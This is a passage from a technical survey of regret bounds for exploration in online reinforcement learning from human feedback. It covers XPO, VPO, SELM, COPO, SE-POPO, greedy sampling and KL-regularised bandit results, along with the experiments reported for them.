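where C_cov is the coverability of the class. With M close to R, this is of order R × exp(2R) × √(C_cov × T).

The proof splits the shortfall of pi_t into two errors. The first is how much the implicit rewards of pi_t underestimate the lead of pi* over pi_ref. The second is the error in the implied reward gap between a response from pi_t and one from pi_ref. When the learner in the three-response example put A's reward at 0.5, its policy implied a lead of 0.0484 instead of 0.1545, an underestimate of 0.1061. It also implied a reward gap of 0.0890 instead of 0.1335, an error of −0.0445. The two errors add up to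 0.0616, the loss per round found earlier.

The exploration term controls the underestimate. Since pi_t minimises the loss, its loss is no higher than that of pi*. So pi_t can underestimate the lead only to the extent that it fits the labels better than pi* does, and the difference in fit due to chance is at most about log |Pi|. Real errors on past comparisons reduce this difference, so the same inequality also limits those errors.

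The gap error concerns responses from the current policy, but the data come from earlier policies, and coverability connects the two. A response counts as new until past policies have together given it enough probability. Over all rounds, the policies place a total probability of at most 2 × C_cov on responses that are still new. Once responses are no longer new, errors on past data limit the current errors on them, up to a factor that grows like log T. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality across rounds then gives the √T, as in the elliptical potential argument.

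Drawing the second response from pi_ref matters because each comparison then measures the gap that appears in the proof. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both responses from pi_t can make exploration fail at small beta, even if pi_ref covers the good responses. If pi_t nearly always gives the same answer, the learner compares that answer with itself. Their theorem also allows other second policies, including any fixed policy.

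VPO's bound shows the cost of drawing both responses from pi_t. For rewards linear in d features, with weights of length at most B, Cen and colleagues prove that regret is at most about

exp(2B + B/beta) × √(K × d × T),

where K is the largest ratio of pi_cal to pi_ref. Their proof also needs the reward gap between pi_t and pi_cal, but the data hold only pairs from the learner's own policies. Converting from one to the other brings in the largest ratio of pi_cal to those policies, which can reach K × exp(2B/beta). At B = 0.5, the exponential factor in the regret bound is 7.4 for beta = 0.5 and about 2 × 10^11 for beta = 0.02. XPO's bound has no such factor, although coverability can itself grow as beta shrinks.

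Both theorems assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of its loss, and the optimism term makes this harder. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features before normalisation, the DPO loss is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. J*(r) is also convex, but the learner subtracts it, so the combined loss may have several local minima. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to get harder as beta approaches zero, where their bound improves most on online DPO. The combined loss becomes convex once beta exceeds roughly R.

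### Moving away from pi_ref or towards rare responses

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2024) derives the same kind of loss by a slightly different route. Its algorithm, SELM, scores an optimistic reward function by how much the best policy's reward exceeds that of pi_ref, minus the KL penalty. Any constant added to the rewards cancels in this difference, so SELM needs no separate calibration. In practice, SELM also replaces pi_ref with the latest policy after each iteration, so the KL penalty is measured against a changing policy. The theorems for XPO and VPO define regret on J with pi_ref fixed.

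The exploration terms of XPO and SELM penalise the responses that pi_ref tends to give, regardless of how often the learner has tried the alternatives. That history affects the loss only through the DPO part. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it directly. Its algorithm, COPO, returns to the confidence ellipsoid and assigns each policy the highest value that any weights in the ellipsoid allow, which equals the policy's estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty about its average features. With linear rewards, the paper gives a regret bound of about kappa × d × √T, the same form as Xiong and colleagues' bound.

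The bonus is simple when every response has its own feature. Bai and colleagues replace it with a count and maximise

−L_DPO(pi) + alpha × (average over pi's responses of 1/√(N(x, a) + lambda)),

where N(x, a) is the number of times response a to prompt x appears in the data. With lambda = 1, a new response has a bonus of 1 and one that has appeared 99 times has a bonus of 0.1.

A count-based bonus treats each appearance of a response as a measurement of that response's reward, but comparisons measure only the gaps between rewards. If the learner has compared A with B 100 times and C with D 100 times, all four bonuses are small, even though the data contain no information about the gap between A and C. The regret analysis for the ellipsoid does not apply to the count here.

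Counting also fails for long text, because a language model rarely writes the same answer twice. COPO estimates the counts with a coin-flipping network, a technique from earlier reinforcement learning research. Each time a response appears, the learner assigns it a new random list of +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict the list from the response. For a response that has appeared m times, the best prediction is the average of its m lists, and each entry of that average has an expected square of 1/m. The bonus is the square root of this estimate, so after four appearances it is about 1/2. The network takes the language model's internal representation of the response as input, so similar answers can share a count.

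### What the experiments show

The VPO, SELM and COPO experiments all used UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 prompts, with a small ranking model, PairRM, in place of human judges. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Each row gives the score after three online iterations, except for the starting models. The VPO figures are from Cen and colleagues and the rest are from Bai and colleagues.

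| Method | Zephyr-7B, length-controlled | Zephyr-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.01 | 4.63 | 22.92 | 22.57 |
| Online DPO | 22.19 | 19.88 | 33.17 | 32.18 |
| VPO | 22.15 | 19.58 | – | – |
| SELM | 24.25 | 21.05 | 34.67 | 34.78 |
| COPO | 26.91 | 23.60 | 35.54 | 32.94 |

Zhang and colleagues report that SELM raised the length-controlled win rate by 16.24 points for Zephyr and 11.75 for Llama. Online DPO, which has no exploration term, raised it by 14.18 and 10.25 points. VPO matches online DPO. COPO has the best length-controlled scores, but its raw win rate on Llama is below SELM's. COPO also leads slightly on six academic benchmarks, averaging 59.9 on Zephyr and 65.2 on Llama, compared with 58.4 and 64.8 for online DPO.

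COPO's lead over online DPO may not come from exploration. After one iteration, COPO was already 5.9 points ahead on Zephyr (26.43 against 20.53) and 2.8 points ahead on Llama. In that iteration both methods train on responses from the same starting model, so COPO's bonus cannot yet have improved the data. The early gap must come from the bonus's direct effect on the policy or from differences between training runs. On Zephyr, the gap had narrowed to 4.7 points by the third iteration. COPO's answers also grew longer in that iteration and its length-controlled score fell from 27.21, which Bai and colleagues suggest may happen because a longer answer can count as novel.

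In their 2024 preprint, Xie and colleagues tested XPO on another Llama-3-8B model. After three iterations, its length-controlled win rate was 29.35%, against 27.33% for DPO without the exploration term. They warn that changing the random seed can move such scores by three or four points. They drew both responses from the current policy, so these runs did not test the sampling rule in the theorem. The published version omits the runs.

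Cen and colleagues measured regret directly in small simulated problems, one of them with ten responses and a single prompt. Averaged over 50 runs, VPO with a suitable alpha had slightly more regret than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run, as one would expect if exploration caused the difference.

### Cheaper updates at the same rate

Merging the steps greatly reduces the computation per update, because the learner does not have to search for the most uncertain comparison. XPO and SELM need only the log-probabilities of some extra responses, and COPO adds a network with hidden layers of 32 and 20 units. XPO's theorem also covers general policy classes, whereas the ellipsoid requires linear rewards.

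The growth in T stays the same. Up to logarithms, the bounds are:

| Method | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| Confidence ellipsoid, Xiong and colleagues | kappa × d × √T |
| Optimistic value behind COPO, Bai and colleagues | kappa × d × √T |
| VPO, Cen and colleagues | exp(2B + B/beta) × √(K × d × T) |
| XPO, Xie and colleagues | (R + M) × exp(2R) × √(C_cov × T) |

For linear rewards, VPO's regret bound grows like d × √T, even though it is stated with √d. The proof treats the class of reward functions as finite and hides the logarithm of its size, which grows with d. A more general version of XPO's theorem replaces coverability with a quantity of about d, and log |Pi| contributes another factor of d under the root, so XPO's bound also grows like d × √T. XPO's bound grows faster with the reward range than the ellipsoid's, in which kappa grows only like exp(R).

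The √T remains because these analyses, like the ellipsoid analysis, do not account for how the KL term reduces the effect of small reward errors. Xie and colleagues expect tighter bounds to be possible when beta is large.

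## Where optimistic exploration stalls and how the choice of comparison repairs it

VPO and XPO both try responses that might be the best, but what the learner finds out also depends on the response it compares them with. For each algorithm, Li and Yan constructed a problem with one prompt and three responses in which the algorithm chooses the wrong response for comparison. The learner then keeps incurring regret for a number of rounds exponential in R/beta or in R.

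### Two uncertain responses and no good one

In the problem for VPO, A has reward 1, B and C have reward 0, and pi_ref is uniform. VPO measures optimism relative to its calibration policy pi_cal, which here gives A more than half the time. Suppose pi_cal always gives A.

The learner starts from the uniform policy, so with probability 4/9 neither response in round 1 is A. The data then depend only on the difference in reward between B and C. Every value of A's reward fits them equally well, so the optimism term determines its estimate. That term favours reward functions under which some policy would beat pi_cal by a wide margin. Since pi_cal gives A, the margin is widest when A's reward is 0 and the reward of B or C is R. The optimal policy for such a reward function gives A with probability at most exp(−R/beta). VPO draws both of its next responses from this policy, so it almost certainly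 learns nothing about A in the next round either.

Over exp(R/beta)/2 rounds the learner draws exp(R/beta) responses, and the chance that none of them is A is about 1/e. Multiplying by 4/9 shows that, if R/beta is at least 3, VPO has a probability of at least 4/(9e), or about 16%, of losing at least 1/2 in every round from the second up to round exp(R/beta)/2. For R = 1 and beta = 0.05, that is about 243 million rounds, and the loss in each is at least 0.96. Changing the optimism weight alpha doesn't help, because the labels contain no evidence against the optimistic guess until A appears.

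VPO can stall if its calibration policy does not favour the best response. Suppose pi_cal is uniform, R is still 1, and B beats C in round 1. Giving B a reward of 1 and the others 0 then maximises both the fit to the data and the optimism term, so the learner chooses B and compares it with itself in every later round. XPO avoids this by drawing its second response from pi_ref.

### An opponent that always loses

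XPO's rule has a different weakness when pi_ref is poor. In the second problem, A has reward R, B has R − 2 and C has 0. The reference policy outputs A and B with probability 1/m each, and C otherwise. Here R = 10 and m = 10,000, so nearly every comparison is with C.

A loses to C about once in 22,000 comparisons, and B loses to C about once in 3,000. Until one of them loses, the data support the maximum reward of 10 for both, and the learner divides its responses equally between them. Comparing A and B directly would show that A is better within a few dozen labels, because A beats B 88% of the time.

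Li and Yan prove that if beta is at most 1 and m is at most exp(R/beta), then with probability at least 1/64 this sampling rule loses at least 0.01 per round until round min(m, exp(R)/2). In the example, that period lasts 10,000 rounds. The problem is worse than these small constants suggest. At beta = 0.1, the rule loses about 0.93 per round, and even in an ordinary run the learner needs about 3,000 comparisons of B with C before it first sees B lose.

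### Why the √T theorems still hold

Both algorithms have regret bounds that grow like √T, but in these examples their regret grows in proportion to T for a very long time. This is possible because the constant in front of √T can be very large. If regret is at least T/2 up to T = exp(R/beta)/2, a bound of C × √T can hold only if C is at least √(exp(R/beta)/8), which is about 7,800 for R = 1 and beta = 0.05.

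With one feature per response, the constant in Cen and colleagues' theorem is about 10^14 in this problem, far larger than the lower bound requires. This leaves room for a much smaller constant, but any √T bound for VPO as it stands must still depend exponentially on R/beta.

By the same reasoning, XPO's constant must grow at least as fast as exp(R/2) when m is large, whereas the theorem has exp(2R). Coverability cannot explain this growth because it is at most 3 for three responses.

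VPO's exponential factor comes from the policy, which at small beta almost never samples a response with a slightly lower estimated reward, while XPO's comes from the sigmoid, which is so flat at large reward gaps that two responses of different quality are preferred to a poor one almost equally often.

### Comparing each policy with the one before it

Li and Yan's algorithm changes both the baseline for optimism and the comparison. In round t it does the following:

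1. Draw one response from pi_(t−1) and one from pi_t, and get a label.
2. Fit the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood plus alpha_t times the best possible lead over pi_t, where the lead is the gain in average reward minus the KL penalty.
3. Let pi_(t+1) be the optimal policy for that reward function.

Suppose the learner has settled on B in the first problem. B is now the baseline, so the optimism term favours a response that could be much better than B. A could be, because the learner has never tried it. The policy moves to A, and the next comparison is between A and B. The learner may later switch back to B or C, but each switch produces another comparison with A. In the second problem, once the learner has moved to A and B, it compares only those two.

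The change would be easy to implement when training the policy directly. Cen and colleagues' rewriting of the optimism term works for any baseline, so if the learner ignores the limit on the range of rewards, the extra term in the loss becomes the average log-probability of the current policy's own responses.

The regret proof bounds the shortfall of pi_t by the sum of two terms. The first is how much better the fitted rewards explain the labels than the true rewards do, divided by alpha_t. The second is the error in the estimated gap between a response from pi_t and one from pi_(t−1), the gap the learner measures in round t.

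It remains to deal with pairs whose true gap is so large that the sigmoid is flat. The learner estimates such gaps badly, but it also stops measuring them. Suppose it has compared a good response a with a much worse response b N times. The data then limit the estimated odds of b beating a to about alpha × R/N. The closed form for the policy raises these odds to the power 1/beta, so relative to a, the learner gives b with a probability of at most about

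(pi_ref(b)/pi_ref(a)) × (alpha × R/N)^(1/beta).

Over T rounds, N can be at most T times this quantity. Solving for N gives

N ≤ (T × pi_ref(b)/pi_ref(a))^(beta/(beta+1)) × (alpha × R)^(1/(beta+1)).

Each of these comparisons adds at most R to the regret, so their total contribution does not involve exp(R). A larger alpha increases this contribution, and a smaller alpha increases the error from the fit, which adds up to about T/alpha. The two balance when alpha is about T^(1/(beta+2)), and regret then grows like T^((beta+1)/(beta+2)).

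Beta can appear in an exponent because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the unit of reward, so a reward gap of 1 always means odds of e to 1. The table leaves out all constants. Its last column gives m^beta for m = 10,000, which is a further factor in the bound.

| beta | Exponent of T | T^exponent at one million rounds | m^beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.505 | about 1,070 | 1.2 |
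| 1 | 0.667 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At the small values of beta that developers use, the rate is almost √T and the factor m^beta is close to 1. By contrast, the regret of XPO's sampling rule can grow at least in proportion to m.

### What the bound requires

For beta above 0, the bound depends on a condition that links people's preferences to pi_ref. Whenever people prefer one response to another at odds of at least tau to 1, pi_ref must not favour the worse response by more than a factor of m. The full bound is

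(tau + m^beta × T^((beta+1)/(beta+2))) × a polynomial in R, log T and the number of responses.

Li and Yan consider the condition reasonable because developers obtain pi_ref by training on answers that people wrote. If pi_ref gives every response a positive probability, some tau and m always satisfy the condition, so its strength depends on how small they can be. Setting tau just above exp(R), for example, makes the condition trivially true but puts exp(R) back into the bound. At beta = 0, the objective includes only reward, and the bound holds without the condition.

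The theorem covers only multi-armed bandits, where there is a single prompt and a finite list of responses with unrelated rewards. Its bound grows at least with the square of the number of responses, so it gives no useful figure for a language model. That would require a version that covers multiple prompts and lets similar responses have related rewards. Li and Yan report no experiments.

They also leave open whether the exponent is the best possible. They conjecture that any method that avoids exponential factors must have regret that grows faster with T, at a rate that depends on beta. The log T bounds for greedy sampling contain a factor of exp(2/beta), even in Wang and colleagues' recent version. This is consistent with the conjecture but does not prove it.

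### Measuring progress by win rate

Earlier in 2025, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had removed the exponential dependence on R from sample complexity in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, solving a problem that Xie and colleagues had left open. They were concerned with questions that have one correct answer. Nearly everyone prefers that answer to a wrong one, which under Bradley-Terry implies a very large reward gap.

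The algorithm, SE-POPO, relies on a subroutine called POPO, which draws one response from the current policy and the other from a fixed "sampler" policy. POPO's optimism concerns how often the policy would beat the sampler, in place of how much reward it would earn:

L_POPO(pi) = L_DPO(pi) − alpha × (average of sigma(beta × log(pi(y)/pi_ref(y)) − beta × log(pi(y')/pi_ref(y')))),

where y comes from pi and y' from the sampler. The bonus cannot exceed alpha, so once a response would beat the sampler almost every time, a higher reward estimate adds almost nothing.

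POPO's guarantee is for preference regret, which adds up how much less often the learner's response beats the sampler's than the best response would. Up to logarithms, it is at most

√(d × T × log(number of reward functions)) + beta × T × KL(pi* ‖ pi_ref),

where pi* is here the policy with the highest reward. There is no exponential factor because the learner observes wins and losses directly and never has to convert them into rewards.

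The conversion is harmless if the sampler is good. In the example with rewards 10, 8 and 0, suppose the learner gives B, so its shortfall in reward is 2. Its shortfall in win rate is only 0.0003 against a sampler that gives C, but 0.38 against one that gives B. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reward of the learner's response is at most 1 higher than that of the sampler's, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate.

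SE-POPO therefore improves the sampler in steps. It runs POPO against pi_ref, uses the resulting policy as the next sampler, and repeats this for about R intervals. Suppose that each policy always gives one response, the best reward is 10, pi_ref's response has reward 0, and each run of POPO ends within 0.01 of the best possible win rate against its sampler. The best response beats the first sampler 99.995% of the time, so POPO's output must beat that sampler at least 98.995% of the time, which requires a reward of at least 4.6. With that response as the sampler, the next output must have a reward of at least 8.8, and the one after that at least 9.9. The proof relies on a gain of only 1 per interval, so it uses about R intervals.

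### A polynomial with a high power

The final policy comes within epsilon of the best reward after about

d × R^7 × log(number of reward functions)/epsilon²

comparisons. The errors from all the intervals leave a final shortfall of about R³ × √(d/T), where T is now the length of an interval. Each interval therefore needs a length proportional to R^6, and having R intervals adds the seventh power.

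With all constants set to 1, d = 10, the logarithm equal to 10 and epsilon = 0.1, SE-POPO's bound is 10^11 comparisons at R = 10. The bound for Xiong and colleagues' ellipsoid method, which grows with the square of kappa, is about 5 × 10^12. At R = 5, SE-POPO's bound is about 8 × 10^8 and the ellipsoid method's is about 2 × 10^8. SE-POPO's polynomial bound is therefore smaller only when preferences are very lopsided, and human annotators could not supply as many comparisons as either bound requires.

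The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features, although the appendix extends it to more general classes. Beta must shrink faster than 1/√T, so the result concerns reward alone and does not bound regret on J at a fixed beta.

It also does not bound the reward lost during learning. About 1/R of the comparisons fall in the first interval, when the opponent is still pi_ref, and the learner's responses there may be far from the best. Each interval restarts from pi_ref and keeps only the sampler from the previous interval, so the earlier intervals serve to prepare a good opponent for the last. Li and Yan's learner updates its opponent in every round and has a regret bound for the whole run.

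A later method reintroduces an exponential factor by returning to reward estimates. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) keep preference regret and a sampler that changes at intervals, and add a bonus for pairs that past comparisons cover poorly. They assume that rewards, rather than win probabilities, are linear in the features, so the theoretical width of their confidence bound contains kappa, as the ellipsoid's width does. In practice, they replace this width with one scaled to the typical uncertainty in the data.

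### What the SE-POPO experiments test

Chen and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model for three iterations, using a reward model to label preferences. The table gives the results after the third iteration. The same reward model judged responses to the held-out prompts, and outside judges scored responses on two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Average answer length |
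|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37 | 36.10 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.01 | 38.23 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33 | 40.12 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO has the best score in each column, but it leads by less than one point on the held-out prompts, the setting that Chen and colleagues consider closest to real use. Its lead on AlpacaEval is larger, but they chose alpha for XPO and SE-POPO using AlpacaEval scores, and DPO has no alpha to tune.

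These runs do not test the sampler schedule, because the implementation draws both responses from the current policy and replaces pi_ref after every iteration. It also drops the part of the bonus that requires new responses from the policy being trained, because generating them was too slow. Chen and colleagues prove that this omission has little effect when beta is small. XPO's runs used the same sampling, so the comparison is between two bonuses, not two choices of opponent.

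A separate experiment with iterative DPO does vary the opponent. After three iterations, the model's win rate was 91.24% when both training responses came from the current policy and 89.44% when one came from the initial model. The difference in average reward was larger. Between the second and third iterations, it rose from −3.35 to −0.02 with both responses from the current policy, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 with the initial model as the opponent. (The paper's table prints the two final rewards the other way round, but its text and its main DPO results support this reading.)

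This is expected when the opponent nearly always loses. The rule that does better in this experiment is the one that makes VPO stall in theory. At the beta of 0.1 used here, a language model's answers probably still vary enough that an answer is seldom compared with itself.

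## Sampling from the current best estimate with no exploration bonus

All the regret bounds so far grow at least as fast as √T, because their proofs treat regret as proportional to the size of the learner's reward errors. Under the KL-regularised objective, regret is closer to the square of the error. Proofs that use this give regret bounds that grow like log T. These bounds hold for a learner with an exploration bonus and, if beta is not too small, for greedy sampling without one.

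### The cost of a reward error

Take a single prompt and let e(a) be the error in the estimated reward of response a. Let pi_s be the optimal policy for the reward r + s × e, so that pi_0 is pi* and pi_1 is the learner's policy. The closed form for the optimal policy gives

J(pi_s) = beta × log Z_s − s × (average of e under pi_s),

where Z_s is the normalising constant for r + s × e. As s increases, beta × log Z_s changes at a rate equal to the average of e under pi_s. That average itself changes at a rate of Var_s(e)/beta, where Var_s(e) is the variance of e under pi_s. Two terms cancel when we differentiate J, which leaves

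dJ(pi_s)/ds = −(s/beta) × Var_s(e).

Integrating from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

J(pi*) − J(pi_1) ≤ (1/(2 × beta)) × (the largest Var_s(e) for s between 0 and 1).

In the three-response example, the learner underestimated A's reward by 0.5, with beta = 0.5. The variance of the errors is at most 0.0625 here, so the bound is 0.0625. The actual loss was 0.0616. Adding a constant to every error doesn't change the variance, so the learner only needs to estimate differences in reward, which are all that comparisons can identify.

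Suppose the squared error after t comparisons is about c/t, as it would be for an average of t independent measurements. The loss in round t is then at most c/(2 × beta × t), and the total over T rounds is about c × log T/(2 × beta). If a proof bounds the loss using the error itself instead of its square, the terms are √(c/t) and the total bound is 2 × √(c × T). Over a million rounds, the sum of 1/t is 14.4, while the sum of 1/√t is about 2,000.

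The variance is taken under policies between pi* and pi_t, but the learner's data come from earlier policies. Optimism and greedy sampling handle this mismatch differently.

### Logarithmic regret with a bonus

In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved the first logarithmic regret bound that does not assume good coverage. Their learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons. The algorithm, KL-UCB, fits the rewards by least squares, adds an uncertainty bonus to each response's estimated reward, and samples from the policy that is optimal for the total. With high probability, the bonus makes every estimate at least as high as the true reward.

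When all the errors are overestimates, increasing s shifts probability towards the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore highest at s = 1, under the learner's own policy. Since the learner draws its next response from that policy, the errors that cost it most are also the ones it is likely to correct. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most a constant times

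(1/beta) × d × log(N × T/delta),

where d is the eluder dimension and N is the size or covering number of the reward class. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − delta.

Zhao and colleagues trace the √T in earlier regret bounds to one step in the proofs. Under the estimated rewards, pi_t has a higher value than pi*, and the earlier proofs drop this difference. Dropping it leaves a sum of bonuses, whereas keeping it leads to a sum of squared bonuses.

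### Dropping the bonus

The bonus is expensive to compute for a neural network. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* does without it and learns from comparisons alone. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw one response from pi_t and one from pi_ref, and get a label.
2. Fit the rewards to all the labels by maximum likelihood.
3. Let pi_(t+1) be the optimal policy for the fitted rewards.

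This learner still explores because the KL term keeps its policy random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward function assigns each response a probability between exp(−1/beta) and exp(1/beta) times its probability under pi_ref. In the three-response example at beta = 0.5, the learner chooses every response at least 4.5% of the time, however wrong its estimates are.

It follows that the probabilities any two candidate policies give to a response differ by a factor of at most exp(2/beta). The proof uses this to replace the unknown policy between pi* and pi_t with pi_t itself, from which the learner does collect data. The regret is then at most

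(4e/beta) × exp(2/beta) × d × log(N × T/delta),

where d is now the eluder dimension for comparisons. (The theorem in the main text shows a factor of exp(1/beta), but the proof in the appendix gives exp(2/beta).) Compared with the bound for KL-UCB, the main cost of omitting the bonus is this exponential factor.

The paper's simulations use linear rewards, six responses and five runs per setting. At beta = 1, the regret of greedy sampling grew about as fast as that of two optimistic versions and ended slightly higher. Greedy sampling also converged at beta = 1/2 and 1/3. These values of beta are all far above those that developers use, so the simulations do not test nearly deterministic policies.

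### Averaging over past policies

Wang and colleagues analysed the same algorithm in September 2026 and removed the eluder dimension from its bound. Their theorem for the Bradley-Terry model assumes that

- prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution;
- there are finitely many responses, and pi_ref gives each of them a positive probability for every prompt;
- the learner chooses from a finite class of N reward functions with values between 0 and 1, and the true reward function is in the class.

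Then for any T of at least 2 and any delta between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − delta,

Regret(T) ≤ C × (1/beta) × exp(2/beta) × log T × log(N × T/delta),

where C is a universal constant.

The eluder dimension enters the earlier proof because that proof tracks how uncertain each new response is, given the past data. Wang and colleagues instead ask how accurate the current estimate is on average over all past policies. Maximum likelihood ensures that its expected squared errors under the t − 1 earlier policies add up to at most a constant times log(N × T/delta). Their average is therefore at most that total divided by t − 1. Any policy between pi* and pi_t gives a response at most exp(2/beta) times the probability that each earlier policy gave it, so its squared error is at most about

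exp(2/beta) × log(N × T/delta)/(t − 1).

This has the 1/t form that leads to log T regret. Every earlier policy had at least a minimum probability of sampling each response, so late in training a response's reward cannot be far from the learner's estimate.

For rewards linear in d features, the eluder dimension grows like d × log T, so replacing it with log T removes a factor of d. The bound still depends on the size of the class through log N, which also grows like d for a linear class. The reduction is largest in problems like the earlier search for one good response among 1,000, where the eluder dimension is at least 999 but log T is only 13.8 after a million rounds.

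The constants in the bound are large. For directly observed rewards, Wang and colleagues prove the bound with explicit constants, so it can be compared with the regret of a learner that never moves from pi_ref. By Hoeffding's lemma, that learner has regret of at most 1/(8 × beta) per round. With N = 1,000 and delta = 0.01, the bound for greedy sampling falls below this only after about 4 million rounds at beta = 1 and 37 million at beta = 0.5. Both figures exceed the 1.4 million comparisons that LLaMA 2's developers collected online.

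### When greedy sampling stops exploring

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Some exponential factor is necessary, as the two-response problem that Xie and colleagues used against online DPO shows. On that problem, a greedy learner that breaks ties in favour of pi_ref behaves exactly like online DPO and can lose at least 1/8 per round for exp(1/(8 × beta))/2 rounds. The worst-case exponential factor for greedy sampling therefore lies between about exp(1/(8 × beta)) and exp(2/beta).

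An exploration bonus avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues also analyse an optimistic learner for Bradley-Terry comparisons. Up to logarithms, its regret is at most the smaller of d/beta and √(d × T), where d is the eluder dimension. The bound for greedy sampling is smaller than d/beta only if d exceeds exp(2/beta) × log T. Over a million rounds, d must for this exceed about 100 at beta = 1, 750 at beta = 0.5 and 300,000 at beta = 0.2.

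One experiment compared greedy sampling with an optimistic learner in a small problem with observed rewards, three prompts and three responses, using values of beta from 2 down to 0.0005. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret when beta was large or moderate. At small values of beta, the greedy policy could settle on a poor response, and the optimistic learner had lower regret.

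### Why √T returns as beta approaches zero

The classical lower bound for bandits, which applies to regret on reward alone, says that every algorithm has regret of order √T on some problem. Since J approaches plain reward as beta shrinks, logarithmic regret on J cannot hold uniformly over all values of beta. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, found where the change occurs for a single prompt with K unrelated responses and observed rewards:

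| Strength of the KL term | Regret of KL-UCB is at most about | Any algorithm can have regret of at least about |
|---|---|---|
| beta above √(K/T) | (K/beta) × log² T | (K/beta) × log(beta² × T/K) |
| beta below √(K/T) | √(K × T) | √(K × T) |

After t rounds spread over K responses, the learner cannot reliably detect reward gaps smaller than about √(K/t). If beta is tiny, the optimal policy almost always gives the best response even when its lead is this small, so a mistake adds the whole gap to the regret. Over T rounds, a gap of √(K/T) produces regret of √(K × T). If beta is larger, such a small gap barely changes the optimal policy, and a mistake adds only about the squared gap divided by beta, which is K/(beta × t). Summing this over rounds gives (K/beta) × log T.

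For a fixed beta, the worst-case regret grows like √T at first and switches to the slower, logarithmic rate after about K/beta² rounds. With ten responses, the switch comes after about 40 rounds at beta = 0.5 and 25,000 at beta = 0.02. Ji and colleagues simulated four responses for a million rounds. Without a KL term, the worst regret kept growing like √T. With beta between 0.002 and 0.2, the growth gradually slowed, more so at larger beta. A language model has so many possible responses that T would never reach K/beta² if their rewards were unrelated. Logarithmic regret is useful there only if the reward class lets the learner generalise from one response to another.

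Shrinking beta to obtain a guarantee on reward brings back √T as well. Converting KL-UCB's bound on J into one on reward against a policy q adds beta × KL(q ‖ pi_ref) per round. Over T rounds, ignoring logarithms, the regret on reward is therefore at most

K/beta + beta × T × KL(q ‖ pi_ref).

The best choice of beta makes this 2 × √(K × T × KL(q ‖ pi_ref)). For greedy sampling, the factor exp(2/beta) prevents beta from shrinking faster than about 2/log T. The bound on its reward regret is then of order T/log T, so the bound on average regret per round falls only as 1/log T.

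### What the response from pi_ref does

As in XPO, the second response is drawn from pi_ref as a baseline. The proof has to control the gap between each reward error and the average error under pi_ref, and each comparison measures that gap. The logarithmic bounds for greedy sampling count regret only for the first response, because pi_ref falls short of the optimal policy by a constant amount each round, and including it would make total regret grow in proportion to T.

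Greedy sampling does not need pi_ref as an opponent to reach log T regret. The averaging argument of Wang and colleagues also works when both responses come from pi_t, since pi_ref gives a response at most exp(1/beta) times the probability that any candidate policy gives it. The exponential factor rises from exp(2/beta) to exp(3/beta), but both responses now improve and their combined regret is logarithmic. The extra factor is only 2.7 at beta = 1, which is worth accepting if users see both responses, but it is about 5 × 10^21 at beta = 0.02.

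### Penalties other than KL

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends logarithmic regret to a family of penalties called f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(pi/pi_ref) over responses from pi_ref, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x × log x gives the usual KL penalty. The theorem requires pi_ref to give every response a positive probability, and the derivative of f to be invertible and undefined at zero. The conditions on f exclude total variation and the plain chi-squared divergence, but allow forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the KL formula, and a sum of KL and chi-squared.

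Their optimistic algorithm compares responses from pi_t and pi_(t−1), as Li and Yan's does. With high probability, the regret of pi_t is at most a constant times

(C_f/beta) × d × log(N × T/delta).

C_f measures how much the optimal policy changes when the reward changes. It is the largest value of 1/(x × f''(x)), where x is the ratio of a candidate policy's probability to pi_ref's. For KL, this expression equals 1 at every x. For the sum of KL and chi-squared, it is 1/(1 + 2x), which is always below 1. For forward KL, it is x itself, which can be large when the policy often gives a response that is rare under pi_ref. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mixed penalty gives a tighter bound than KL, but changing f also changes J and its optimum, so the two bounds apply to different objectives.

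A second algorithm has no bonus and more often samples responses whose probabilities would change most if their estimated rewards were wrong. For KL, a response's sensitivity is proportional to its probability, so this rule is the same as sampling from the greedy policy. Greedy sampling collects useful data under KL partly because it most often samples the responses whose reward errors affect its policy most. The algorithm also mixes in policies tilted towards high and low estimated rewards, in case the estimates are badly wrong. The learned policy's shortfall is guaranteed to be of order d/T once T is large enough, but this guarantee does not bound regret during learning.

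In simulations with ten responses, the second algorithm did better than the optimistic one. Greedy sampling was competitive with both, although the paper has no theorem for it under general f.

### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that "temperature-zero regret" stops growing. This regret is the reward a learner would lose by always giving the response with the highest estimated reward. During training, the learner instead draws both responses at random from pi_t. The measure ignores the quality of those responses and the KL penalty.

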